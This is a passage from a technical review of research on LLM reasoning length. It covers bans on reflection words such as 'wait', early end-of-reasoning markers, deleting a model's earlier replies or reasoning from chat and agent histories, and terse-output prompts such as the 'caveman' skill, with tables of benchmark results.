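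Later results were less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the model's performance improved with the fourth "Wait" and got worse with the fifth. It attributed most of the apparent link between longer reasoning and higher accuracy to capping the length, which made the model do worse than it would have without a cap.

Forcing a word also prevents the model from stopping, so some of the gain may come from the additional reasoning, whatever word begins it. Qian and colleagues prolonged reasoning with any of 15 words, including "So" and "Hmm". On grade-school problems, their method's accuracy kept rising with the token budget after the unmodified model's had leveled off at about 1,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, their method outperformed the unmodified model only with budgets above 6,144 tokens.

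### Blocking the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped three large reasoning models from generating 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify". They ran each model five times on each of three mathematics competitions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the ban.

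| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

A change of two points on AIME is less than one problem per run, so the table shows neither a clear loss nor much of a gain. Solutions that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens while still reasoning counted as wrong, which favors any method that shortens them. Wang and colleagues also used a prompt to make QwQ-32B skip its reasoning. It still wrote some, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.7%, perhaps partly because this test had a lower token limit. Accuracy evidently depended far more on the reasoning than on the 17 words.

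The ban hurt some models. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a small model that reasons about images, lost 7.3 points on one visual test, where its output shrank by 60%. Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, because these models learned to reason by distillation and Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-32B is also the largest of the four, so size may explain the difference. Ding and colleagues penalized eight reflection words in their small distilled model and tested it on MATH-500, where most problems are easier than those on AIME. Its solutions were about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss in accuracy. The difficulty of the problems therefore seems to matter as well as the training.

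A model can also learn to solve such problems without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs the models still almost never wrote it.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, compared two ways of suppressing about 30 words, including "wait" and "hmm" but also "I", "we" and "let". They either prompted the model to avoid the words and use formal language, or blocked the words in software. They tested the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), AIME 2024 and GSM8K. The table shows the percentage correct on the first attempt.

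| Benchmark | Model | No suppression | Instruction | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.5B | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 7B | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.5B | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.5B | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 7B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

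Suppression raised accuracy in eight of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other eight. When each model had 16 attempts per question and needed only one correct answer, suppression helped in 13 of the 16 comparisons. More varied guessing can also raise that score, especially on questions with few possible answers. The models also had to finish within 4,096 tokens, which is short for reasoning models on hard problems, so suppression may have helped partly by making solutions fit.

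As a control, Yu and colleagues suppressed ordinary words such as "near" and "total" instead of reflection words such as "wait". In every comparison, first-attempt accuracy was lower with the ordinary words suppressed, so the models depended less on the reflection words than on an arbitrary set of words.

The models still checked their work when the words were blocked. In one GSM8K solution, a model that could not write "wait" wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its answer. GPT-5.4-mini classified almost all of the 7B model's reflective GSM8K solutions as still reflective after blocking. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still checked its result against both original equations under their ban, but it no longer worked through the same algebra five times.

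The instruction worked differently from blocking. On GSM8K, it removed reflection from many of the 7B model's solutions, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points, about twice as much as with blocking. On MMLU-Pro, it increased the use of some prohibited words, including "wait", perhaps because the prompt mentioned them. Counting reflection words would therefore give a developer a poor idea of how much checking the model did.

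Counting the checks with a language model can also be unreliable. Kou and colleagues had a panel of people label 60 sentences by OLMo-3, and from those labels estimated that the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. Labels from one of the two language models that judged the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

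Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish their hidden reasoning and start the answer. To save tokens, some methods insert this marker early, for example once the model is confident of a trial answer. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods with four models on mathematics and science questions. Sometimes a model wrote the marker again in the middle of its answer, as if its reasoning had only just ended.

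This happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's answers with one method and 23% with the other. The rates were 16% and 28% for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, but under 3% for the other two models. Without the software's intervention, the rate was zero for all four.

The text before the repeated marker resembles reasoning. In one test of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, this text had a median length of 4,674 tokens and contained 22 "Wait"s, while the text after the marker had 463 tokens and no "Wait". Across 168 of this model's answers, the text before the repeated marker tended to be longer when the program had cut off more reasoning (correlation 0.67).

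The resumed reasoning can cancel much of the saving. One method shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning from 4,868 tokens to 2,707 on average, but its answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, which offset about three-quarters of the reduction.

Some of that text was useful. Koh and colleagues increased attention from the answer to the inserted marker, which usually stopped the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from resuming its reasoning. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the model had resumed reasoning without this change, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. On the other 401, it rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the overall score hardly changed. They suggest that the resumed reasoning had partly made up for what the program cut off.

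Blocking the repeated marker did not stop the reasoning either. Over all five benchmarks, this model's answers grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens on average, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%. Adding a few words before the inserted marker to announce the answer worked much better, even though a reader would skip them. The model then repeated the marker in only 0.1% of answers. Its answers averaged 444 tokens, and accuracy was 74.6%.

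Reasoning can also appear in the answer when a developer turns the reasoning section off. Qwen3 models have a mode in which the software supplies an empty reasoning section. In an example from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote "wait" in its answer in this mode. On AIME 2024, its output in this mode averaged 4,062 tokens and was correct 24% of the time, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63% in the reasoning mode.

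Training can strengthen this tendency. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning section empty and rewarded correct answers. Accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflection words increased from 1.3 to 13.0 per answer. To test whether the model was using its reasoning mode, they found eight directions in its internal vectors that separate that mode from the non-reasoning mode. They then reset the trained model's values along these directions to the original model's values, which removed 75% of the gain.

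Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found the same kind of dependence in nine trained versions of three models. Reversing the shift toward the reasoning mode removed 42% to 79% of the gain, depending on the version. Pushing the original models' internal vectors toward that mode, without any training, recovered 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain, but it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reflection words per point of accuracy as training did. So the same internal change can bring both reflection words and better answers, but the number of words is a poor measure of the benefit.

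Hesitations, alternatives and checks in an answer may be reasoning that the model would normally have done in the hidden section, even if they look like padding. This is most likely when a developer has turned that section off or a program has cut it short. If the calendar agent runs without hidden reasoning and writes "Wait, 2028 is a leap year" just before it edits the parser, removing that sentence could make the edit worse, unless the agent works out the leap year somewhere else. Removing only the word "wait" would probably do little harm.

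## Deleting a model's earlier messages from the conversation

A developer can also let a model write freely and delete the text before the next turn. Later answers may get worse if the model would have used the text, or better if the text contained a mistake. In ordinary chats, deleting most of a model's earlier replies usually does little harm to its later answers. In agents that use tools, the effect ranges from no loss in performance to almost complete failure.

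### Chats with most of the replies removed

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. They tested Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. At each user message after the first, the model wrote a reply from each of five versions of the conversation history. GPT-5 compared each reply with the one written from the full history and picked the better one or declared a tie. It agreed with human annotators at least 90% of the time.

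| History the model received | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| Everything | – |
| All user messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary | Often as good or better |
| Only the latest exchange | Often as good |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| Nothing but the current message | Much worse |

The summaries and the latest exchange used about an eighth as much context as the full history. When the context included full replies, the models sometimes rehashed them instead of addressing the new message. The median reply was about 25% shorter with summaries.

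A language model classified 36.4% of the later user messages in these conversations as self-contained, meaning that they didn't depend on what came before. Other messages depended only on the user's own earlier messages. For example, one user rejected a proposed design for a set of storage drives and listed new requirements specific enough for a model to start from scratch. But another user had asked for citations and then complained that "the second one" didn't work, and no model could address the complaint without seeing the citations.

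The earlier replies in the main experiment came from the two collections, so most were written by a different chatbot from the one being tested. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which the history contained each model's own replies. In that version, the models often did about as well with only the user's messages as with the full history.

A developer who wants almost no loss in performance will save much less than the eightfold figure suggests. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier replies. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance but used 87% of the tokens.

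### Context pollution

Deleting a reply can help because models sometimes stick too closely to what they wrote before. In one of the conversations, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a two-dimensional map. Three messages later the user wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to another such method. When the model could see its earlier code, it wrote t-SNE code that kept the UMAP code's measure of distance between data points, which caused a bug. Without the earlier code, it wrote correct t-SNE code.

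Errors or habits in a model's earlier messages can carry over into its later ones, which Huang and colleagues call context pollution. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for context pollution, and it flagged 104 (14.3%). In the most common kind, the model kept to its earlier approach despite a new instruction. Qwen3-4B, for example, wrote another version of a piece of code when a user asked it to reflect on the code. Other replies reused unsuitable code or repeated a false claim.

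To check whether a long history alone could cause this, they replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length. None of the 96 flagged cases they tested still showed the problem. But this result was almost certain, because a false fact cannot carry over from a reply that has been removed. The replacement text was also unusual input, and in one case GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies. The 14.3% figure also doesn't measure the net effect of keeping replies, because it leaves out the turns in which an earlier reply helped.

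In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied one form of pollution with a much simpler task. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. In each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They counted a later answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

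The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history had no errors, which suggests that length does some harm by itself. Sinha and colleagues suspect that errors lead to more errors because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation, and a series of mistakes is likely to be followed by another. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were not. But reasoning does not prevent every kind of pollution, since Qwen3-4B was reasoning when it misread the request to reflect on the code.

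### Replacing replies with "Acknowledged"

In the replacement experiments by Li and colleagues, a simulated user revealed each of 627 instructions piece by piece over a conversation. The instructions covered six types of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving word problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, all five models scored 0.137 to 0.224 lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. Earlier work had found that in such conversations models often answer before they have all the details and then rely on that answer.

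Replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" raised the average score over 2,973 conversations by only 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. If the early replies had caused most of the loss, removing them should have recovered most of it. In the 264 conversations that Li and colleagues used to test the effect of length, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one.

The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on writing code. Four of the models gained, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. Scores on code may have fallen because the deleted replies contained draft programs that the model could have improved. The design otherwise favors deletion, because the user's messages together contain the complete instruction.

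Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations, replaced one reply at a time, let the model rewrite everything after it, and compared the final score with the original one. In 63.7% of the conversations, replacing at least one reply raised the score. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

The choice of conversations makes deletion look better than it is. Li and colleagues picked conversations in which the model had done well when given the whole instruction at once and badly when given it in pieces. In 157 of the 237, the task was pass-or-fail and the model had failed, so a replacement could not make the result worse. All the harmful replacements must come from the other 80 conversations, where they made up about a third of replacements. Each conversation also had about six replies to try, which made it more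 likely that at least one replacement would improve the result by chance.

Unedited reruns are a fairer comparison. In 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, 57 replacements did better than a rerun, 35 did worse and 127 did the same. A developer would also need to know in advance which replies to remove, and a reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely helped to identify them.

### Agents that lose their reasoning

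An agent's history contains hidden reasoning and tool results as well as visible messages, and most experiments on agents delete the reasoning. Between March 26 and April 10, 2026, a bug in Claude Code accidentally deleted it too. The program normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that the model can use its reasons for earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the stored keys and values would have expired, so the history would need to be processed again, and a shorter one would take less computation.

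Instead, the program cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current job disappeared. Users reported that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

Anthropic didn't report scores for Claude Code with and without the bug. Until April 7, Claude Code also ran at a lower default level of reasoning. Users had noticed that too, so we can't tell from their complaints how much harm the bug did. Anthropic's limit on message length began on April 16, after the bug was fixed. But one would expect an agent to repeat itself when it no longer has a record of what it decided.

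The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) compared how its model M2 performed with earlier reasoning kept in the history and with it removed. The table gives the scores on five tests of agents.

| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |

The loss was largest on Tau², which simulates customer service, and smallest on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. However, the company's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains from keeping the reasoning. MiniMax designed M2 to carry its reasoning from one step to the next, so removing it both takes away information and gives the model a kind of history it wasn't designed for. It's unclear from these scores how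 much each effect contributed to the loss.

OpenAI reported a smaller gain for GPT-5. Its score on the retail part of Tau-Bench, an earlier version of the customer service test, rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers switched to the company's newer interface, the Responses API, and passed earlier reasoning back to the model. OpenAI says the score rose because the model no longer has to rebuild its plan after every tool call.

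### Sending past messages back

In a guide with examples for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI now advises developers who manage the conversation history themselves to send back every output item, including the encrypted reasoning. On models that support it, the "all_turns" setting includes the available reasoning from earlier turns in the model's input. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists this feature for the GPT-6 models and says that tool calls with GPT-6 Astra require the Responses API.

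A history can also lack its "commentary" and "final_answer" labels, even when all the words are there. If GPT-5.5 treats an intermediate update as its final answer, OpenAI tells developers to check whether their software has preserved the labels. A likely reason is that without labels, the history seems to show an agent that finishes its work with remarks like "I'll open the date parser", and the model continues the pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says the labels matter most when the model writes notes before tool calls, uses tools repeatedly, or gives a final answer after several updates.

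When a long-running agent's history is too long to keep in full, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends that the shortened version preserve completed actions, current assumptions, identifiers, tool results, unresolved obstacles and the next goal. Greetings and narration are not on the list, but an assumption may appear only in a progress note.

Other companies have different policies, which Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) compare in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. Anthropic's servers remove reasoning from old turns by default, but developers must send back the reasoning for tool calls in progress. Google warns that leaving reasoning out can degrade performance, while DeepSeek advises developers to discard it. Services that pass a conversation from one company's model to another's usually drop all the old reasoning.

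### Why one model collapses and another doesn't notice

Li, Jia and colleagues measured how that deletion affected the performance of eight open models. Each session had two to eight user messages and required the model to call software functions, and an automatic checker scored the final state. The deletion removed all reasoning from before the latest user message but kept every earlier tool call and result. The table gives the percentage of sessions that succeeded.

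| Model | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Size does not explain the differences, since the three models with 32 billion parameters include the worst affected and two that hardly changed. Missing information probably does not explain a fall from 52% to under 1% either, because the conversation still contained the record of what the model had done. In one session, Baichuan-M2-32B made a single call and then stopped. Li, Jia and colleagues suggest that the old reasoning keeps some models on course. These models may also stop behaving normally because a history of actions without reasoning is so unlike their training.

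Training could explain the Qwen3 results as well. The standard software for formatting Qwen3's conversations removes old reasoning by default, so these models may have learned to work without it. Li, Jia and colleagues also deleted the reasoning from a quarter, half or three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's history, and its success rate stayed between 53% and 56.5%.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), by a different team, reports that keeping old reasoning improved Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5% on a version of the same benchmark. In the table above, Qwen3-8B gained nothing from it, and the 95% interval excludes a gain of more than 2.2 points. The two teams may have handled the reasoning in the current turn differently. Small samples can also mislead. In an early test with 40 tasks, GLM-Z1-32B seemed to lose ten points from deletion, but with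 794 tasks the loss was 1.3.

Deleting an agent's earlier reasoning can change how it works even when it still succeeds. In one session, Qwen3-8B succeeded either way, but its tool calls rose from 6 to 410 when its old reasoning was deleted. When the deletion began partway through a session and removed only the earliest reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B repeated a tool call exactly in 66% of sessions, up from 17%, and in one of them it listed the same folder 418 times.

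### Coding agents and the cost of forgetting

The largest experiment on coding agents found little harm from deleting reasoning. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two agent programs, both using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. They deleted between a quarter and all of the reasoning in old turns, which included observations, plans and guesses about the cause of a bug, and left the latest two turns intact. Averaged over the seven versions of this deletion, the two agents solved 72.4 and 74.4 tasks, compared with 72.6 and 74.6 without deletion.

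Tool output mattered more. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted all tool output from old turns, the agents still solved 69 and 70 tasks, but their typical runs were 19% and 73% longer. The agents had to reread files, and did so up to five times as often when the contents had been deleted as when they were still in the history. When the researchers deleted whole turns (reasoning, tool calls and output), the agents solved only 59 and 43 tasks.

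Keeping recent reasoning also helped. Deleting all reasoning without the two-turn delay did not reduce the number of solved tasks, but it made one agent's typical run 35% longer and more than doubled the length of the other's. The agents also wrote more new reasoning per turn when their old reasoning was deleted, so the deletion partly moved the work to later turns.

Deleting text from the history can cost more than keeping it. A provider can reuse stored keys and values only up to the first token that differs from the previous request, and it charges less for tokens it can reuse. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues assumed that reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Under that assumption, none of the 42 combinations of agent and delayed deletion was cheaper than leaving the history alone, although 26 would have been cheaper if every input token had cost the same. The Claude Code bug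 had the same effect, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

### Where else the information is

Chats and agents keep the information that later turns need in different places. In a chat, most of the requirements are in the user's messages, which usually aren't deleted. An agent works for a long time between user messages and draws its own conclusions, some of which end up in its files. After the calendar agent has corrected the parser, the corrected code and the passing test record most of what it worked out. But if the agent had first checked the time zone and found nothing wrong, no file would show this. Without its notes, it might check the time zone again when the user reported another problem with dates.

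Experiments in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) support this explanation. The researchers stopped an agent at fixed points, changed what it could see and scored what it did next. At one point, the agent scored 0.872 with its full reasoning and 0.675 with all of it deleted. At another point, where the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, it scored 0.759 with or without its reasoning. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, it ran another command and got the same error.

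They also deleted all old reasoning throughout 80 complete tasks, and the average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8. Most of the increase came from computer security tasks, while the score on coding tasks stayed the same. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the average by 5.3 points, so the comparison run may have scored unusually low.

Old notes also matter less when the agent reasons before each action. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two Qwen models move files, some of them locked. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the commands and messages in its history. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, at most 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, however much of its earlier text remained. Without reasoning,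 the figure was 22.8%. But in sessions twice as long, keeping all the old reasoning reduced the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned at every step.

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested visible messages separately from hidden reasoning, which few others have done. Most of the agent's visible replies contained a short note about its reasoning. The table shows how many of 400 decisions broke the rule about locked files when the history kept these replies and when it kept only the commands.

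| Model | Reasoning before the command | Commands only | Replies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 21 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 39 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 4 | 3 |

An agent's visible notes can therefore be useful in later turns if it does not reason in a hidden section, but deleting them made almost no difference in this task when the agent did reason that way.

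The notes helped only while they were true. In 75 cases, the last note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a message announced that its lock had been switched. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when its notes were in the history, and in 10 when they were deleted. When the notes were kept and the model reasoned before acting, it still moved the file in 21 cases.

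## Telling a model to write less

A length instruction is a prompt that tells the model to write less. The model never gets to use the text it leaves out, whereas when a developer deletes old messages, the model has already had one chance to use them.

Anthropic added an instruction to write less to Claude Code on April 16, 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write at length. A new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input) limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic tested the prompt with individual lines removed, using a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the new line, and Anthropic withdrew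 it on April 20.

The earlier tests may have missed the drop because they were too small or covered other kinds of task. The drop could also be partly due to chance, since it appeared in one evaluation from a larger set, and Anthropic published neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared in two models, although related models tend to fail on the same tasks. The 3% could mean either percentage points or a proportion of the original score. If an agent had completed 50% of its tasks, it would fall to 47% in the first case and 48.5% in the second.

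We also don't know which text mattered. If the evaluation graded the code from a single request, the shorter final replies probably did no harm, since they come after the code. A shorter note between tool calls could have left out a diagnosis or plan that the model needed for a later edit. But the model could also see the limits while it was reasoning, so it may have reasoned less or differently. Testing the two limits separately and counting the hidden reasoning tokens would have narrowed down the cause, but Anthropic published no such comparison.

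The limit would not have affected the calendar agent. Its longest note, which contains the diagnosis, has 17 words. The limit would matter more on a harder job, where an agent may need several sentences to explain what it found.

Anthropic also wrote that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing one line from a finished prompt measures its effect with all the others present. If another line also encouraged brevity, the two might have done harm together that neither would have done alone.

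### Coding agents that talk like cavemen

Two outside tests of the caveman skill, which programmers argued about in April, found no clear loss in Claude Code. JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) covers about 240 runs, including a main round with 82 usable pairs.

In the main round, Claude Sonnet 5, at a low reasoning setting, did each task once with the skill forced on and once without it. Automatic tests scored each result from 0 to 1. With the skill, the score was higher on 8 tasks, lower on 10 and the same on 64. The average score was 0.311 with the skill and 0.326 without it.

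That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82). But it is also 1.5 points, or nearly 5% of the original score, so the test doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3%. With this many scores changing, JetBrains would have needed roughly 1,900 pairs to detect a three-point loss reliably. A first run with only ten tasks had overstated both the saving and the loss. The skill seemed to save 29.5% of output tokens, compared with 8.5% in the main round, and to lower the average score from 0.38 to 0.25.

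In *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, Cavaglione (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 real software issues from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. It solved 86 of 92 with the ordinary prompt and 83 with the caveman prompt. With so few tasks, a loss of about three percentage points is too small to distinguish from chance.

Coding agents save little this way because they write little prose. In Cavaglione's ordinary runs, prose made up 13.3% of the output, and the rest was tool calls, file contents and code. With the caveman prompt, prose fell to 9.5% of the output, and the average output fell from 15,300 tokens to 13,200. If those shares apply to the averages, the agent wrote about 800 fewer tokens of prose and 1,300 fewer of everything else, so most of the saving came from text that the prompt was not meant to shorten.

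On about a third of the tasks, the caveman prompt increased the output. In the most extreme case, the agent made 69 tool calls with the caveman prompt and 24 without it, though it fixed the bug both times. With the prompt, it searched the rest of the program for uses of the function it had changed, then edited a second file unnecessarily. Cavaglione suggests that a model told to be terse often uses the tokens it saves to explore more, but one run per version can't establish this.

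The same problem affects the comparison of the agent's code. Both versions solved 79 of the tasks, but only three pairs of solutions were identical. Two runs with the ordinary prompt would probably have differed as well, and Cavaglione did not compare two such runs, so the differences are not enough to refute the skill author's claim that the code stays the same.

### Terse answers to exam questions

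Telling a model to be terse shortens its output more when most of that output is prose. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested eight models on 11,465 questions from five datasets, including GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and the science and mathematics part of MMLU. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences, and another asked for a telegraphic style without articles, conjunctions or prepositions.

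The telegraphic style cut the average cost per question by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three of the four paid models. On GSM8K, none of the four lost more than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, and GPT-4o gained 4.1. The accuracy of a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 82.4% to 72.3%.

The reduction in length depends on the baseline prompt, which asked for full sentences and may have made the models write more prose than they would have by default. The telegraphic prompt also told them to show each reasoning step. In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A telegraphic solution can still include 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, so the model can drop the full sentences and still refer back to its intermediate results.

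Some of the apparent gains in accuracy came from how the responses were marked. Software searched each response for a final answer and marked the response wrong if it found none. With the telegraphic prompt, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy on the MMLU questions rose from 36.5% to 71.9%, but the share of responses in which the software found an answer also rose, from 49% to 88%. The full-sentence responses were limited to 400 tokens, and some may have reached the limit before giving an answer. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore disregard gains where the software found answers in fewer than 95% of the baseline responses.

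Removing the same kinds of words from the question did much more harm. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.8% to 74.4%, and the other three paid models wrote longer responses, which raised their average cost. A likely reason is that a filter removed words from the question by part of speech, whether or not they mattered, while a model writing tersely can keep the words that matter.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports a much larger benefit from brevity. Large models gained 26.3 percentage points when the prompt limited them to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 on reading comprehension. Hakim argues that without such limits, large models elaborate too much and introduce errors.

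But Hakim tested brevity only on the 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which small models had beaten large ones in an earlier test of 31 models. The large models answered about 40% of these correctly with the ordinary prompt, so a change of prompt could correct more answers than it could spoil. The small models, which had done well on the same problems, lost 3.1 points. Choosing problems this way would produce changes in these directions even if brevity had no general benefit, although it may not account for the whole 26-point gain. A second prompt that changed the style but not the length would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity.

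The gain is about two points when averaged over all 1,485 problems. Hakim did not test brevity on the other 1,370 problems, where a loss of just over two points would cancel the gain. The claim that brevity reverses the ranking of large and small models also depends on only 13 problems in mathematics and 11 in science. When the prompt asked for only the answer, without reasoning, accuracy fell for both large and small models.

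### Answers that need more words

In these tests, the response only had to contain the right number, letter or word. Brevity can do more damage when a good answer has to explain something. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, asked 17 models questions based on false or satirical stories. One was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A good answer would reject the premise, but one model described a secret agreement with Italy.

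The experimenters compared several neutral system prompts with several that asked for brief answers. When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20%. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that a rebuttal usually needs more words than a brief answer allows, so the model has to choose between a short false answer and an unhelpful refusal.

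Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "No country does" is short and correct. An instruction to answer in a few words may also lead the model to assume that the question has a short factual answer, such as the name of a country, and to supply one. In either case, the result concerns what the answer contains and does not show that the models reasoned less well.

In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of content more directly. They asked three small open models for complete answers of about 200 words to 330 varied questions. The instruction reduced output by 45.3%, and the average score from another language model fell from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10. That model marked 22.0% of the answers as incomplete, compared with 14.7% without the instruction. It tended to flag omissions that human readers did not, so both percentages are probably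 too high.

Asking a model for a short answer still works better than cutting off a long one. When Alyosify and colleagues combined the instruction with a rule that made the model stop at the end of a sentence, the answers scored 8.04, compared with 6.46 for ordinary answers cut to the same length.

A length limit can also act as a target. With the combined method, Mistral-7B's mathematics answer grew from 183 tokens to 260. The stopping rule can only shorten an answer, so the instruction must have lengthened it.

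### Asking for more text

Researchers have also tried asking agents to write more as they work. *ReAct* (2022) treated language as another kind of action, so an agent could write thoughts between moves. People wrote sample thoughts for a few solved examples, and the model imitated them. On multi-step questions and fact checking with access to Wikipedia, *ReAct* did better than an agent that only acted, and about as well as a chain of thought.

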